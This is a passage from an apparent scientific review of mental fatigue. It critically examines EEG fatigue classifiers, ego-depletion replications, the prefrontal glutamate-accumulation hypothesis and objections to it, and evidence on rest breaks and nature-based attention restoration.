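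Which measure should be the standard depends on the question. If the question is how demanding the work feels, the person's own rating is the standard, and an EEG index that contradicts it has failed. If the question is whether a supervisor will miss the next fault, the standard should be detection of faults, including some that the experimenters insert. EEG would then be useful if it predicted misses better than elapsed time and a one-question rating. The classifier by Kamrud and colleagues has not passed that test, since its labels were based on elapsed time. Detection also has limits as a standard, because people can keep up their performance while the strain affects them in other ways, for instance in their choices after a day's work.

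### Other sources of error

Muscle activity is a particular problem for classifiers, because a network learns to use any signal that improves its predictions. Scalp, jaw and neck muscles contribute strongly to the beta and gamma bands, which supplied 128 of the 320 features in the cross-task network. The team removed blinks, but that does not by itself remove the signal from muscle tension. If people gradually clench their jaws during dull tasks, a network could detect the decrement in new people and new tasks without using brain activity. Retraining the network without the beta and gamma bands would help to test this.

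Sleepiness can change the EEG in the opposite direction from mental fatigue. Alpha power generally rises with mental fatigue, but Kamrud and colleagues cite studies in which it rose in sleepy drivers and fell in sleepy pilots. A classifier trained on rested volunteers might therefore label a pilot who had slept badly as fresh. The researchers suggest that sleepiness may explain why their network failed for some people, but they could not test this. They recommend that future experiments track sleepiness throughout.

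Time of day raises a similar problem, because alertness rises and falls over the day whether or not a person is working. In a session that begins after lunch, the "fresh" recording may fall in the early-afternoon dip and the "tired" one after it. The six drivers on the real railway did the same two-hour session one after another, so each did it at a different time of day. Recording each person at the same hours on a day without the demanding task would separate the effect of the task from that of the time of day.

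Test-retest reliability is the extent to which a measure gives the same result when the same person returns in the same state. Researchers often express it as the share of total variation that comes from stable differences between people, which can make a measure look better for monitoring than it is. Suppose fresh alpha values have a standard deviation of 5 between people and 2 from day to day within each person. Reliability is then 25 / (25 + 4) = 0.86, which is high. Yet the difference between two days has a standard deviation of 2.8, so a rise of at least 4, as in person A, would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

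A classifier can at best reproduce the definition of fatigue built into its training labels, and more data will not correct that definition. The cross-task study defined fatigue as the last quarter of a task, and the driving dataset defined it as the last five minutes of driving before people's questionnaire answers indicated fatigue. Yin and Zhang reported 65% to 69% accuracy on new people, using labels based on task settings meant to cause low or high fatigue, whether or not performance fell. In the driving dataset, someone who reported no fatigue but missed alarms would be labeled as not fatigued, and a detector that flagged that person as fatigued would be scored as wrong.

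## Whether mental work uses something up

A classifier trained on ratings or errors cannot detect a harmful effect that appears only after the work. Psychologists have long looked for such effects as evidence that mental work uses something up.

### Ego depletion

In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues put hungry students in a room with chocolate cookies and a bowl of radishes. They let some students eat the cookies and told others to eat only radishes. Then everyone worked on puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for the cookie eaters and 21 for a group that had seen no food. Baumeister's team concluded that resisting the cookies had drawn on a limited supply of self-control, and called the effect ego depletion.

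Many experimenters adopted this two-task design. One group starts with a task that needs self-control and the other with an easier version, and then both groups do the same unrelated task. Because the second task is new to everyone, a difference between the groups cannot come from boredom with it. In 2010 Hagger and colleagues combined 198 such tests and found an average effect of d = 0.62, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the self-control group would do worse than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 67% of the time. But journals are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect, so an average of published results tends to be too high.

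Gailliot and colleagues proposed in 2007 that the limited supply was blood glucose. They reported that glucose fell after self-control tasks, and that sugared lemonade restored performance but artificially sweetened lemonade did not. Later studies could not replicate the early glucose findings, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why does a long day of thinking tire you out*. Molden and colleagues found in 2012 that just rinsing the mouth with a sugar solution improved performance, although this supplies the brain with almost no energy. In *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions* (2022), Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues add that the brain's total energy use hardly changes with mental work, and ask why a general fuel shortage would affect self-control but not vision.

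In 2007, Michael Inzlicht and Jennifer Gutsell used EEG to look for signs of depletion in the brain. In their small experiment, some people suppressed their emotions during an upsetting film while others just watched it. Everyone then did the Stroop task, naming the ink colour of words such as "red" printed in green. Those who had suppressed their emotions did worse and had a smaller error-related negativity, the brief brain response to one's own mistakes. Inzlicht and Gutsell concluded that exerting self-control had weakened the system that detects when people's actions differ from their intentions. However, the response also tends to be smaller in people who care less about their mistakes, so a loss of motivation would explain the result just as well.

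Groups of laboratories later tested the effect with plans registered in advance. In the 2016 test by Hagger and colleagues, people first pressed a key for words containing the letter e, but the depletion group had to hold back if another vowel was close to the e. Baumeister and his collaborator Kathleen Vohs objected that this took little self-control, because people had not first formed a habit of responding to every e. Vohs and colleagues then ran a larger test, published in 2021, in which each laboratory used one of two other procedures. Dang and colleagues ran a third test that year, using the Stroop task to cause depletion.

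| Test | Laboratories | Participants | Effect (d) | Chance that a "depleted" person does worse than a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues, 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 | 52% |
| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 | 53% |

The 95% interval in the 2016 test ran from −0.07 to 0.15, which rules out anything near the 0.62 in the earlier literature. Vohs and colleagues calculated that their data were four times as likely under no effect as under a true effect of around 0.30. When they included the people their planned rules had excluded, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. Dang and colleagues also found a statistically significant effect, of 0.10.

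A small effect of brief tasks may therefore exist, but an experimenter would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06. The early experiments often had only a few dozen people and could not have detected such a small effect reliably, so chance and selective publication probably account for most of the large effects found in them.

### Whether brief tasks tire anyone

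Defenders reply that about ten minutes of self-control is too little to deplete most people. Ordali, Marcos-Prieto and colleagues (2024), in *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity*, tested this by extending the first task to about 45 minutes. One group did tasks that required decisions and self-control, and the other did similar tasks that did not. Both groups then played games for money, including one in which players chose between sharing a resource peacefully and trying to seize it.

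In a first sample of 44 people, 86% of the comparison group and 41% of the fatigued group chose the peaceful option. The difference was also significant in a second sample of 403 people. Fatigued people in the second sample were less likely to punish players who had not contributed to a common fund and more likely to punish someone at random. Other decisions, such as how much to give away or contribute, did not differ significantly between the groups in either sample.

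In the first sample's EEG recordings, delta power (1 to 4 cycles a second) over the front of the head rose more in the fatigued group. Waves this slow are typical of deep sleep. Ordali and colleagues suggest that small areas of an overworked cortex briefly enter a sleep-like state while the person is awake. People with a larger rise were somewhat more likely to play aggressively (p = 0.04).

The behavioural difference is large and appeared in both samples, which is not true of most depletion experiments, but its meaning is less certain. Both samples also took a standard test of holding back a response, and the groups did not differ in how their accuracy or speed changed. If 45 minutes of work had weakened self-control in general, the groups should have differed on that test. Participants may instead have made aggressive moves in the money game because a tedious task had irritated them. Independent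 laboratories would need to repeat the experiment, particularly since Baumeister, who proposed ego depletion, edited the paper for the journal.

The argument about duration also weakens the older case for depletion. If ten minutes of self-control seldom tires anyone, the many experiments that used ten-minute tasks should rarely have found an effect. People who make this argument can still believe that long work has after-effects, but they can't cite those experiments as support. *Operational drift* (2026) applies similar reasoning to research on recovery in natural surroundings, where influential experiments used attention tasks of only 5 to 10 minutes. It suggests that such short tasks may produce boredom instead of fatigue.

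### Six hours of hard or easy work

Wiehler and colleagues had people work for 6.25 hours, and analysed data from 24 who did hard versions of two tasks and 16 who did easy versions. Both groups saw a red or green letter every 1.6 seconds. In the switching task, they used the letter's colour to decide whether to classify it as vowel or consonant, or as upper or lower case. The colour changed 12 times in every 24 letters in the hard version and once in the easy version. In the N-back task, people compared each letter with the one three places earlier in the hard version, and with the one just before it in the easy version.

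Everyone had trained the day before until they reached 90% correct at the hardest level. On the test day they did 350 blocks of 24 letters in five sessions. The letters took about 3.7 hours. They spent most of the remaining time making choices about money, four after each block. An average of 90% correct over the day earned €50.

Each choice was between a smaller reward with little or no drawback and €50 with a larger one. The drawback was a delay of up to a year, half an hour of the switching task after the experiment, half an hour of pedalling an exercise bike, or the risk of winning nothing in a lottery. The experimenters carried out some of the choices for real. They had also adjusted the smaller rewards for each person so that in the morning everyone chose the smaller reward about half the time, which left room for a change in either direction.

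To analyse the choices, the team first estimated what each option was worth to a person. For a reward R after a delay of D days, the value is

V = R × exp(−kD)

where a higher k means that the person discounts delayed money more steeply. With k = 0.005, for example, €50 in three months is worth about €32 today. For effort, the value is R − kE², where E is the level of effort. The model then gives the chance of choosing the low-cost option, which can be written as

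P(low cost) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[β × (V_low − V_high) + b]))

Here β is how consistently choices follow the values, and b is the low-cost bias. If two options are worth the same to someone and b is 0, the person picks the low-cost one 50% of the time. If b rises to 0.4, that becomes 60%, although neither option has changed in value. If tiredness only made the person more erratic, β would fall, and they would still pick the low-cost option about 50% of the time when both were worth the same.

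The usual signs of fatigue did not separate the groups over the day, but the choices did.

| Measure | Change over the day | Did the groups change differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fell by about 1 percentage point per session | No (p = 0.61) |
| Response time | No significant change | No (p = 0.20) |
| Self-rated fatigue (0 to 100) | Rose by about 9 points per session | No (p = 0.85) |
| Low-cost bias | Rose with hard work | Yes (p = 0.02) |
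| Pupil dilation during choices | Fell with hard work | Yes, from 1.4 to 3.5 seconds after the options appeared |
| Prefrontal glutamate, compared with visual cortex | Fell with easy work | Yes (p below 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the reference substance) |

The bias increased for delay, mental effort and physical effort, but not for the lottery. Wiehler and colleagues argue that waiting and making an effort require impulse control, whereas accepting a risk does not. The lottery results also suggest that participants had not merely become cautious or careless, since that should have changed their lottery choices too. Participants did not choose faster as the day went on, so there is no sign that they had started to rush.

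The evidence for the bias is moderate. The team tested three parameters of the choice model, and a result of p = 0.02 would narrowly miss significance after the usual correction for three tests. But they had found the same bias in earlier studies, so they did not pick it out of this dataset alone. In their 2016 experiment, participants also made more impulsive choices after hard work than after easy work of the same length.

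Wiehler and colleagues say that comparing groups with equal working time rules out time and boredom as explanations. But they measured hunger and stress, not boredom or irritation, so one group may have been more bored than the other. People who have switched rules thousands of times may want a quick reward simply because the day was unpleasant. That could explain a shift towards immediate money and away from more effort even if the brain's abilities had not changed.

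The fatigue ratings are also hard to interpret. Participants didn't know about the other group, so the two groups may have given similar ratings to different feelings. Wiehler and colleagues consider whether the cognitive control system can tire without the person noticing. If so, asking operators how tired they feel would miss the kind of fatigue that affects their choices.

### Glutamate in the prefrontal cortex

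Wiehler and colleagues then looked for a chemical change that could make control harder to exert. Glutamate was a promising candidate because it could either run out inside neurons, which need it, or build up outside them, where too much disrupts signals and can eventually damage neurons.

The team scanned people in the first, third and fifth sessions with a 3-tesla scanner. They measured one block in the left lateral prefrontal cortex and one in the visual cortex, each 35 by 25 by 15 millimetres. Before the experiment, they expected the amount of a substance to change in the prefrontal cortex of the hard-work group and stay the same everywhere else.

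By the end of the day, prefrontal glutamate was higher in the hard-work group than in the easy-work group when measured relative to creatine (t = 2.27, p = 0.03) or myo-inositol (t = 2.23, p = 0.03). Relative to N-acetylaspartate, another common reference, the difference was not significant (t = 1.68, p = 0.10). Glutamate in the visual cortex did not differ between the groups. The prefrontal gap arose mainly because glutamate fell in the easy-work group, not because it rose in the hard-work group.

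News coverage often described the result differently. A press account that Deric Bownds quoted on his MindBlog (2022) said glutamate rose by about 8% in the hard-work group. The paper reports that, contrary to expectation, the difference came from the decrease in the other group.

Standard spectroscopy cannot separate glutamate inside cells from glutamate outside them, so a second scan measured how easily glutamate and glutamine, a closely related substance, move through the tissue. Their movement sped up over the day in the prefrontal cortex of the hard-work group, as the team had predicted, but changed little in the easy-work group. Molecules spread more freely outside cells than inside them, so Wiehler and colleagues took the faster movement as a sign that glutamate had collected between the cells. They acknowledge that it could also reflect a shift within cells or a change in the balance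 of glutamate and glutamine.

### From glutamate to costlier control

The proposed explanation is that holding rules in mind and overriding habits makes prefrontal neurons release glutamate. During hours of hard work, they release more than the surrounding cells can clear, so some accumulates. The brain somehow detects this and gives more weight to the drawbacks of further control, so people exert less control unless the reward clearly justifies it. As a result, prefrontal activity falls while they compare options, and they increasingly choose whatever requires less waiting or effort.

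This claim differs from the early researchers' idea of depletion because the problem is too much of a substance, not too little. It also explains why people can keep working accurately. A correct letter earned a known amount, which could offset the extra effort, while the benefit of a wise financial choice was harder to judge. The account also fits the recovery seen when Reteig and colleagues offered a late reward.

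Wiehler and colleagues measured the first and last steps of the chain, the glutamate signal and the choices. Nobody measured glutamate outside the cells, or any mechanism that could detect it. The fall in prefrontal activity was found in the 2016 experiment, where different people did a similar day's work. In slides at the Collège de France, Pessiglione described a mediation analysis of that experiment, in which prefrontal activity statistically accounted for the effect of fatigue on impulsive choice. In the 2022 experiment, the pupil recordings serve instead as an indirect sign that people put less effort into choosing.

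The brain measurements are only weakly linked to the change in people's choices. Among people doing hard work, those whose glutamate and glutamine moved more freely by the end of the day also tended to show a larger increase in low-cost bias, with a correlation of 0.43. With about 24 people, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.71. The correlation for glutamate concentration was 0.30 and not significant. Wiehler and colleagues reply that a weak correlation is expected if the brain keeps glutamate within limits by reducing activity. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because the hypothesis then fits both a strong and a weak correlation.

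They also built a simple model to see whether the unexpected fall in the easy-work group could fit:

next level = X − c × X + a × A

where X is the current level of glutamate, c is the share cleared at each step, A is prefrontal activity and a is the amount released per unit of activity. Suppose the level starts at 10 and c is 0.1. If the work releases 1 unit per step, release and clearance balance and the level stays at 10. If easier work releases only 0.6, the level drops to 9.6 after one step and eventually settles at 6.

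The model therefore reproduces the result if glutamate is already high in the morning. Wiehler and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar scanner and new instructions may have raised it. However, they proposed this after seeing the data, and the model needed different settings to fit the concentrations and the diffusion results. A scan before the first task would have shown whether the starting level was unusual. The researchers describe the evidence as correlational and say that only an experiment that changes glutamate directly could show that it is a cause.

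### Möller's objection

Harald Möller, a physicist at the Max Planck Institute in Leipzig, checked whether the reported amounts of glutamate are plausible. In *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance* (Möller, 2022), he took the difference between the groups at the end of the day to be 10% to 11%. Spectroscopy typically detects about 10 millimoles of glutamate per litre of cortex, so the difference is about 1 millimole per litre.

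Almost all of this glutamate is inside cells. The space between them makes up about a fifth of the cortex and normally contains only about 3 micromoles of glutamate per litre. If the extra millimole had collected there, the concentration would have reached about 5 millimoles per litre, well over a thousand times the normal level. Tens of micromoles per litre are enough to kill neurons within minutes. Möller estimates that even if every synapse released its stored glutamate at once, the signal would rise by only 0.15%, far below what the method can detect.

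The figures also undermine the diffusion result. At 3 micromoles per litre in a fifth of the volume, glutamate outside cells contributes less than a hundredth of 1% of the signal, so almost none of any measured change in how freely glutamate moves can come from there. Möller accepts that a small, harmless build-up between cells could still occur, but current spectroscopy could not detect it.

He suggests several other explanations. Active brain tissue burns more fuel, and the chemical cycle that burns it exchanges material with glutamate, so a higher reading may reflect greater energy use. Glutamine, which is not toxic and is hard to distinguish from glutamate at 3 tesla, could have accumulated instead. The decrease in the easy-work group may mean that simple tasks became automatic and needed less energy as the day went on. He concludes that it remains plausible that some metabolic resource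 runs out, an explanation Wiehler and colleagues had considered and set aside.

Möller's estimates are approximate, but the gap he identifies is so wide that it would remain even if they were off by a factor of two or three. They remove the main reason for believing that a toxic build-up of glutamate caused the shift in choices, though they don't cast doubt on the shift itself.

Later writers have treated the hypothesis with varying caution. A commentary in the same journal issue, *Fatigue: Tough days at work change your prefrontal metabolites* (2022), said only that glutamate may be a marker of mental fatigue. In an abstract for a February 2026 seminar, listed under CNRS, Pessiglione still attributed fatigue to the accumulation of potentially toxic by-products. *Operational drift* presents glutamate accumulation as an established cause, while *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability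 and Delayed Recovery* (2026) describes only an association between daylong work and the spectroscopy signal. Calling it an association is safer because the finding comes from 40 people in one laboratory.

### Other measurements of glutamate

Shorter experiments have found that glutamate levels change soon after a task begins. In *A preliminary study of dynamic neurochemical changes in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex*, Oh, Berrington and colleagues (2024) scanned 12 people at 3 tesla for 12 minutes in each of three conditions. The combined level of glutamate and glutamine was higher during a 2-back memory task than while people stared at a cross, but not significantly higher than while they only had to spot the letter X. It showed no significant trend over the 12 minutes. Earlier studies they cite found rises of 2.7% to 3.9% during similar memory tasks.

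Part of the signal therefore depends on whether people are doing anything. Wiehler and colleagues scanned people while they worked, so a single reading at the end of the day is hard to interpret. A higher level after hours of hard work could be a lasting effect of the day or the immediate effect of doing a harder task during the scan. Scanning both groups during the same easy task, at the start and end of the day, would distinguish between these explanations.

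Scanners with a stronger magnetic field, such as 7 tesla, can separate glutamate from glutamine better. The review *Functional Magnetic Resonance Spectroscopy* lists two 7-tesla studies of the Stroop task, in which glutamate in the anterior cingulate cortex rose by 2.6% and 3.2% in healthy people. *Functional magnetic resonance spectroscopy of glutamate in schizophrenia and major depressive disorder* reports the later study, in which glutamate fell during a second block, mainly in patients. Responses had also become faster, and the researchers suggested that practice might explain the fall. Möller likewise proposed that glutamate fell with practice in the easy-work group.

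*Functional Magnetic Resonance Spectroscopy at 7 Tesla*, a more recent paper by Kaiser, Xiao and colleagues, reports changes in glutamate and lactate while 28 young adults matched symbols to digits. This work shows that better scanners can follow brain chemistry during a task, but it does not test fatigue, because none of these experiments compared a long day of hard work with a long day of easy work.

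Researchers can measure glutamate outside cells directly in animals. Shehreen, Hassani and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive engagement induces area-specific fingerprints of dopamine, acetylcholine, serotonin, glutamate and GABA*, placed fine chemical probes in the prefrontal cortex and striatum of two monkeys. They sampled for 20 minutes at rest and 20 minutes while the monkeys learned which feature of an object earned a reward, with the rule changing every 45 to 60 trials. Glutamate levels alone did not distinguish work from rest in the prefrontal cortex, and the team saw no sign that glutamate had accumulated. Levels of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, distinguished the two states with 69.5% accuracy.

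Of these measurements, this one is closest to the quantity in the hypothesis, but 20 minutes is a small part of a working day. Shehreen and colleagues suggest that glutamate may accumulate only under heavier demands. Longer sessions with the same probes could test that, ideally with an easy task of equal length for comparison.

### How these tasks differ from monitoring

A radar operator mostly watches and rarely responds, whereas people in the daylong experiment responded every 1.6 seconds. Those in the hard-work group also had to constantly update their memory or switch rules. The easy-work group is the closer comparison because its members did a simple, repetitive task for more than six hours. They reported about as much fatigue as the hard-work group, but their choices did not shift significantly. If this result applies to quiet monitoring, an operator might feel exhausted after a watch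 without becoming more impulsive.

Researchers who see vigilance as hard work would dispute the comparison. Keeping a goal active for hours without prompts may demand more control than responding to a steady stream of letters. Otto and colleagues describe experiments in which people preferred updating the contents of memory often to holding the same contents for longer, which suggests that sustained holding itself takes effort. A long watch could then resemble the hard version, though for a different reason. Kondo, Terashima and colleagues (2023), in *Prefrontal GABA and glutamate–glutamine levels affect sustained attention*, linked prefrontal chemistry to a task closer to monitoring, in which people followed gradually changing scenes or stories, but they did not study a full day's work.

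The time scales also differ. Detection usually starts to fall within the first half-hour of a watch, whereas the low-cost bias developed over hours in which accuracy barely changed. A substance that builds up slowly over a day is unlikely to cause people to miss signals after 15 minutes. The vigilance decrement and the low-cost bias may be separate effects, so evidence for one should not count as evidence for the other.

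Overuse of the visual system might matter more for someone watching a screen. In *Neural fatigue by passive induction*, Ioannucci, Chirokoff and colleagues (2023) flashed patterns in one quarter of people's visual field for about 40 minutes. Afterwards, the odds of correctly judging a target there had fallen by nearly half, but they had not changed significantly in the other quarter tested. Boredom or low motivation should have affected both quarters. Activity in the visual cortex also carried less information about where the patterns had appeared. These results contradict the idea that only control regions tire. Wiehler and colleagues' scans of the visual cortex could not show whether it tires too, because both of their groups saw the same stream of letters.

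Control room operators face choices like those in the daylong experiment. An operator who sees a doubtful reading can accept it or spend ten minutes checking it against other instruments. Accepting it is easier, and a tired operator might do so more often while still responding promptly to every alarm. To test this, experimenters could give people optional checks at the start and end of a long watch, with a real penalty for accepting a false reading. They could then compare these people with others who had spent the same hours on something undemanding.

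## Rest breaks and recovery

If mental work uses something up, a break should restore it. But a break should also help people who are only bored or sleepy, so improvement afterwards does not by itself show that the work used anything up.

### Fifteen minutes of sitting or cycling

In *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) compared two kinds of break in the same people. In three sessions about a week apart, nineteen young adults spent 30 minutes pressing a space bar whenever a red dot appeared, at unpredictable intervals of 2 to 10 seconds. In one session they worked straight through. In the other two they took a 15-minute break halfway, once sitting and looking at a black cross and once riding an exercise bike at moderate effort (about 140 to 153 beats a minute for a 22-year-old with a resting heart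 rate of 70).

Responses were faster in the three minutes after a break than in the three minutes before it, and cycling and sitting helped about equally. The paper doesn't report the gain in milliseconds. Its F statistics imply that the average gain was 0.93 times the standard deviation of individual gains after cycling and 0.97 times after sitting, so most people improved, but the gain may have been small.

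People had slowed again by the last three minutes of the task, which began 12 minutes after work resumed. Compared with the first three minutes, their responses were 11.8% slower without a break, 8.3% slower with the seated break and 7.0% slower with the ride. The slowing did not differ significantly between sessions (p = 0.14), and Wang and colleagues concluded that the benefit was transient. With 19 people, however, the result could also mean that the benefit had shrunk but not disappeared.

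The analysis also left out responses slower than 500 milliseconds, which the team counted as lapses. These matter most for someone on watch. The experiment shows that breaks speed up ordinary responses, but not whether they prevent lapses.

The two breaks helped equally, but the EEG changed differently after each. After cycling, theta made up a smaller share of total power over the frontal and parietal areas, and delta made up a larger share over the centre of the head. After sitting, neither changed at first, but by the end of that session the delta share was lower than at the start. Wang and colleagues suggest that cycling helped people control their attention more efficiently and suppress distracting thoughts, while sitting preserved their mood and motivation.

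These interpretations go well beyond the data. Shares of total power depend on each other. If theta supplies 20 units out of 100 and delta grows by 10, theta's share drops to 18% although theta itself has not changed. The increase in delta after cycling was also not significant once the team corrected for multiple tests. People whose theta changed more after cycling did not improve more (r = 0.12). In the session with the seated break, those whose delta fell further tended to slow down more (r = −0.43, p = 0.07), the opposite of what a sign of preserved motivation should show.

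The paper also reports that only sitting protected people from distress, because distress rose significantly in the other two sessions but not in that one. A direct comparison doesn't support this, since the change in distress did not differ significantly between the three sessions (p = 0.89). People filled in the questionnaire only before and after the whole session, so the study did not measure how they felt when they got off the bike.

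### Shorter breaks

Break length probably matters. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and Kwok that compared breaks of 1, 5 and 10 minutes. Longer breaks restored performance more, but it then fell more steeply. An earlier study in Wang's own laboratory found no significant recovery after a 5-minute rest. In *Mid-Task Break Improves Global Integration of Functional Connectivity in Lower Alpha Band*, however, a break reduced both the loss of efficiency and the changes in brain connectivity that came with fatigue.

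*Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined 22 samples, totaling 2,335 people, to estimate the effect of breaks of up to 10 minutes. Breaks made people feel more vigorous (d = 0.36) and less fatigued (d = 0.35). The average effect on performance was 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.37. After cognitive tasks, the kind closest to monitoring, it was −0.09, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.20. Short breaks thus seem to improve how people feel more reliably than how they perform.

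Breaks improved performance by about 0.07 standard deviations more for each extra minute. This estimate comes from comparing different studies, and three of the samples that did cognitive tasks had breaks of only 8 to 10 seconds. The poor result for cognitive work may be due to very short breaks, or the benefit of longer breaks may be due to easier work. In 12 of the 22 samples, the comparison group also had a break or free time, which would make breaks look less useful than they are.

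*Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* (Schumann, Steinborn and colleagues, 2022) does not count a waiting period as a rest break if the person must stay ready to respond. By this definition, an operator who spends ten minutes on watch with nothing to do is still working.

### How long fatigue outlasts the work

Jacquet, Poulin-Charronnat and colleagues followed 15 people for 20 minutes after a demanding task (*Persistence of Mental Fatigue on Motor Control*, 2021). For 32 minutes, not counting short pauses, participants watched letters and digits alternate on a screen. They pressed a key when a letter matched the previous letter, and judged whether each digit was odd or even. The experimenters had set each person's pace at the fastest speed that still allowed 85% accuracy. Participants pointed at 40 targets as quickly and accurately as they could before the task, straight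 after it, and 10 and 20 minutes later. Between these tests, they chatted with the experimenter about their work and hobbies.

People felt more fatigued during the task. Their fatigue then eased, but was still above its starting level after 20 minutes. Theta and alpha power, recorded at rest, rose over the same period. Pointing was no slower immediately after the task, but it slowed gradually and was significantly slower than in the first test only at 20 minutes. Because the measurements stopped there, Jacquet and colleagues conclude that the effects last at least 20 minutes.

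The impairment was absent when the work ended and appeared 20 minutes later, so it did not really persist. The researchers suggest that switching to a new task briefly masked the fatigue. But nobody did the pointing tests without the demanding task, so people may also have slowed because they had grown bored with pointing or drowsy in the booth. Drowsiness would also raise theta and alpha. In a pilot test, five rounds of pointing after 16 minutes of the task did not slow people down, which makes tired muscles a less likely explanation but does not rule out boredom.

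Recovery followed a different order in a longer experiment than in Jacquet's, where pointing got worse as people began to feel better. Magnuson, Doesburg and McNeil (2021) gave 20 people an hour of the N-back task, and their alpha power was above its starting level 30 and 60 minutes after they stopped. Magnuson's thesis, *Neural and motor responses to mental and physical fatigue*, appears to describe the same experiment. It reports that motor performance recovered by about 40 minutes after the task, but people still felt more fatigued an hour after the task than at the start.

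How long fatigue lasts also depends on the kind of work. Jacquet and colleagues cite a comparison of three tasks in which felt fatigue stayed high for 10 minutes after a simple reaction test like Wang's, 50 minutes after a Stroop task and 60 minutes after a task that required keeping track of context. Vigilance was not impaired half an hour after any of the three. Fatigue ratings may also depend on what people are doing when they give them. In *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction*, fatigue averaged 0.45 for the hard version of an attention task but 0.26 for an easy task at the end of the session, close to the 0.23 recorded at the beginning.

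Brain activity can take minutes to settle even after brief work. *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery* cites this finding as evidence of delayed recovery. In *Endogenous Human Brain Dynamics Recover Slowly Following Cognitive Effort*, Barnes, Bullmore and Suckling (2009) scanned 14 people with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. In each of two sessions, participants rested for about 9 minutes, did an N-back task for 9 minutes and then rested for 19. They did the 1-back version in one session and the harder 2-back version in the other.

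The team measured how strongly the signal at one moment resembled the signal at later moments. Their index, the Hurst exponent H, lies between 0 and 1. In the model they used, the correlation between neighbouring readings is

r = 2^(2H − 1) − 1

At H = 0.5, neighbouring readings are uncorrelated. If H falls from 0.8 to 0.7, their correlation drops from 0.52 to 0.32, and the signal becomes more irregular.

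H was lower just after the task than just before it, then recovered. Barnes and colleagues estimated that recovery took about 6 minutes, or up to 15 depending on the load. Recovery was slower after the harder version in parts of the temporal and parietal cortex, and in the default mode network, a group of regions that is less active during demanding tasks. These times are approximate because each value of H needed more than two minutes of scanning. The baseline was also unstable, since H changed significantly between the last two resting measurements before the task.

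The difference between the two loads is harder to explain by drift, because the sessions were otherwise the same. But the change in H was unrelated to people's speed or accuracy in the task, and they had no second task during the recovery period. The brain may take several minutes to return to its earlier state without the person being any less able to work.

### Does nature restore attention?

Attention restoration theory, which the psychologist Stephen Kaplan set out in 1995, holds that people have a limited ability to direct their attention and that deliberate concentration tires it. According to the theory, this ability can recover while people watch natural scenes such as moving clouds or rustling leaves, which hold attention without effort.

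Two early studies popularized the idea that nature restores attention. In 2005 Berto had people do a 5-minute attention test, look at pictures and repeat the test. Sensitivity (d′) improved in those who saw nature. In 2008 Berman and colleagues reported better attention after a walk in nature than after a walk in a city. In a second experiment, with 12 people, they reported better attention after about ten minutes of nature pictures.

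According to *Operational drift*, neither result has held up well. Neilson and colleagues repeated Berto's experiment in 2021 and found no restoration. Berto's nature group had started with a lower score than the city group and ended at a similar level, which could happen if its first score was low by chance. Also in 2021, Johnson and colleagues ran a version of Berman's picture experiment and found no benefit for executive attention. Their meta-analysis of 14 studies, with 612 people, found no reliable effect either. In a later preregistered experiment by Hartanto and colleagues, nature videos did not improve working memory.

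*Operational drift* faults the design of experiments on nature and cognition. It cites a 2025 review of 80 experiments by Bell and colleagues, which found small average benefits for cognition. Only 29% of the studies explicitly tried to induce fatigue, and people who are not tired have nothing to recover from. Many experiments also compared nature only with a city, so a difference could mean that traffic and crowds worsened performance, not that nature improved it. The paper recommends confirming that performance has fallen before people see any nature, and adding a neutral third setting.

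Participants in the other 71% may also have been tired. According to the same paper, one team gave people 75 minutes of tests before their walk without calling it a fatigue induction. If people were not tired, neither the failed replications nor the original successes are evidence for or against the theory.

However, requiring a fall in performance would exclude fatigue that appears only in people's choices. Wiehler and colleagues found this kind of fatigue in a daylong experiment, which the paper cites as evidence of real fatigue. A study of nature's effects could measure such choices as well as give an attention test.

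Schumann and colleagues read the theory as an account of how people recover in their free time and at weekends, so ten minutes of looking at pictures may not test it at all. For now, nature reliably improves mood, but the evidence that it restores attention better than other kinds of rest is weak.

### Interest, alertness or capacity

A break could restore interest (willingness to continue with this particular task), alertness (how awake a person is), or capacity (how well the person can do the task when awake and trying). Only a loss of capacity would support the idea of depletion.

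Schumann and colleagues note that theories of a drained resource and theories of satiation, in which people become fed up with a task, make similar predictions about breaks. Simple before-and-after comparisons therefore cannot separate them. EEG does not distinguish them either, because cycling and sitting changed it differently but helped equally.

A better experiment would give some people a break while others kept working, and then offer half of each group a large reward for accuracy. It would include both obvious and faint signals.

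| If the break restored | What to measure | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Sensitivity with and without the reward | The reward removes the advantage of having had a break |
| Alertness | Missed obvious signals and sleepiness | Both fall after a break, and also after bright light or caffeine without one |
| Capacity | Sensitivity to faint signals in alert, rewarded people | The advantage of the break remains |

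The reward might itself wake people up, so the experimenters would need to measure sleepiness in every group.

The existing evidence is only suggestive. In *Cross-Modal Conflict Increases With Time-on-Task in a Temporal Discrimination Task*, people were still not keen to resume after a 12-minute rest (median motivation 3, range 1 to 7), so a break does not necessarily restore interest. Helton and Russell, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that rest helped a vigilance task more than switching to another task did. This is evidence against boredom with the first task being the whole explanation, although the second task may have drawn on the same capacity.

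*Exploring the potential effects of different frequencies of flashing light stimulation* reports that, after an hour of the N-back task, reactions improved most clearly in people exposed to light flashing 20 to 30 times a second. Ratings of sleepiness changed little, so if the light did make people more alert, they hardly noticed it.

### Overnight and across working days

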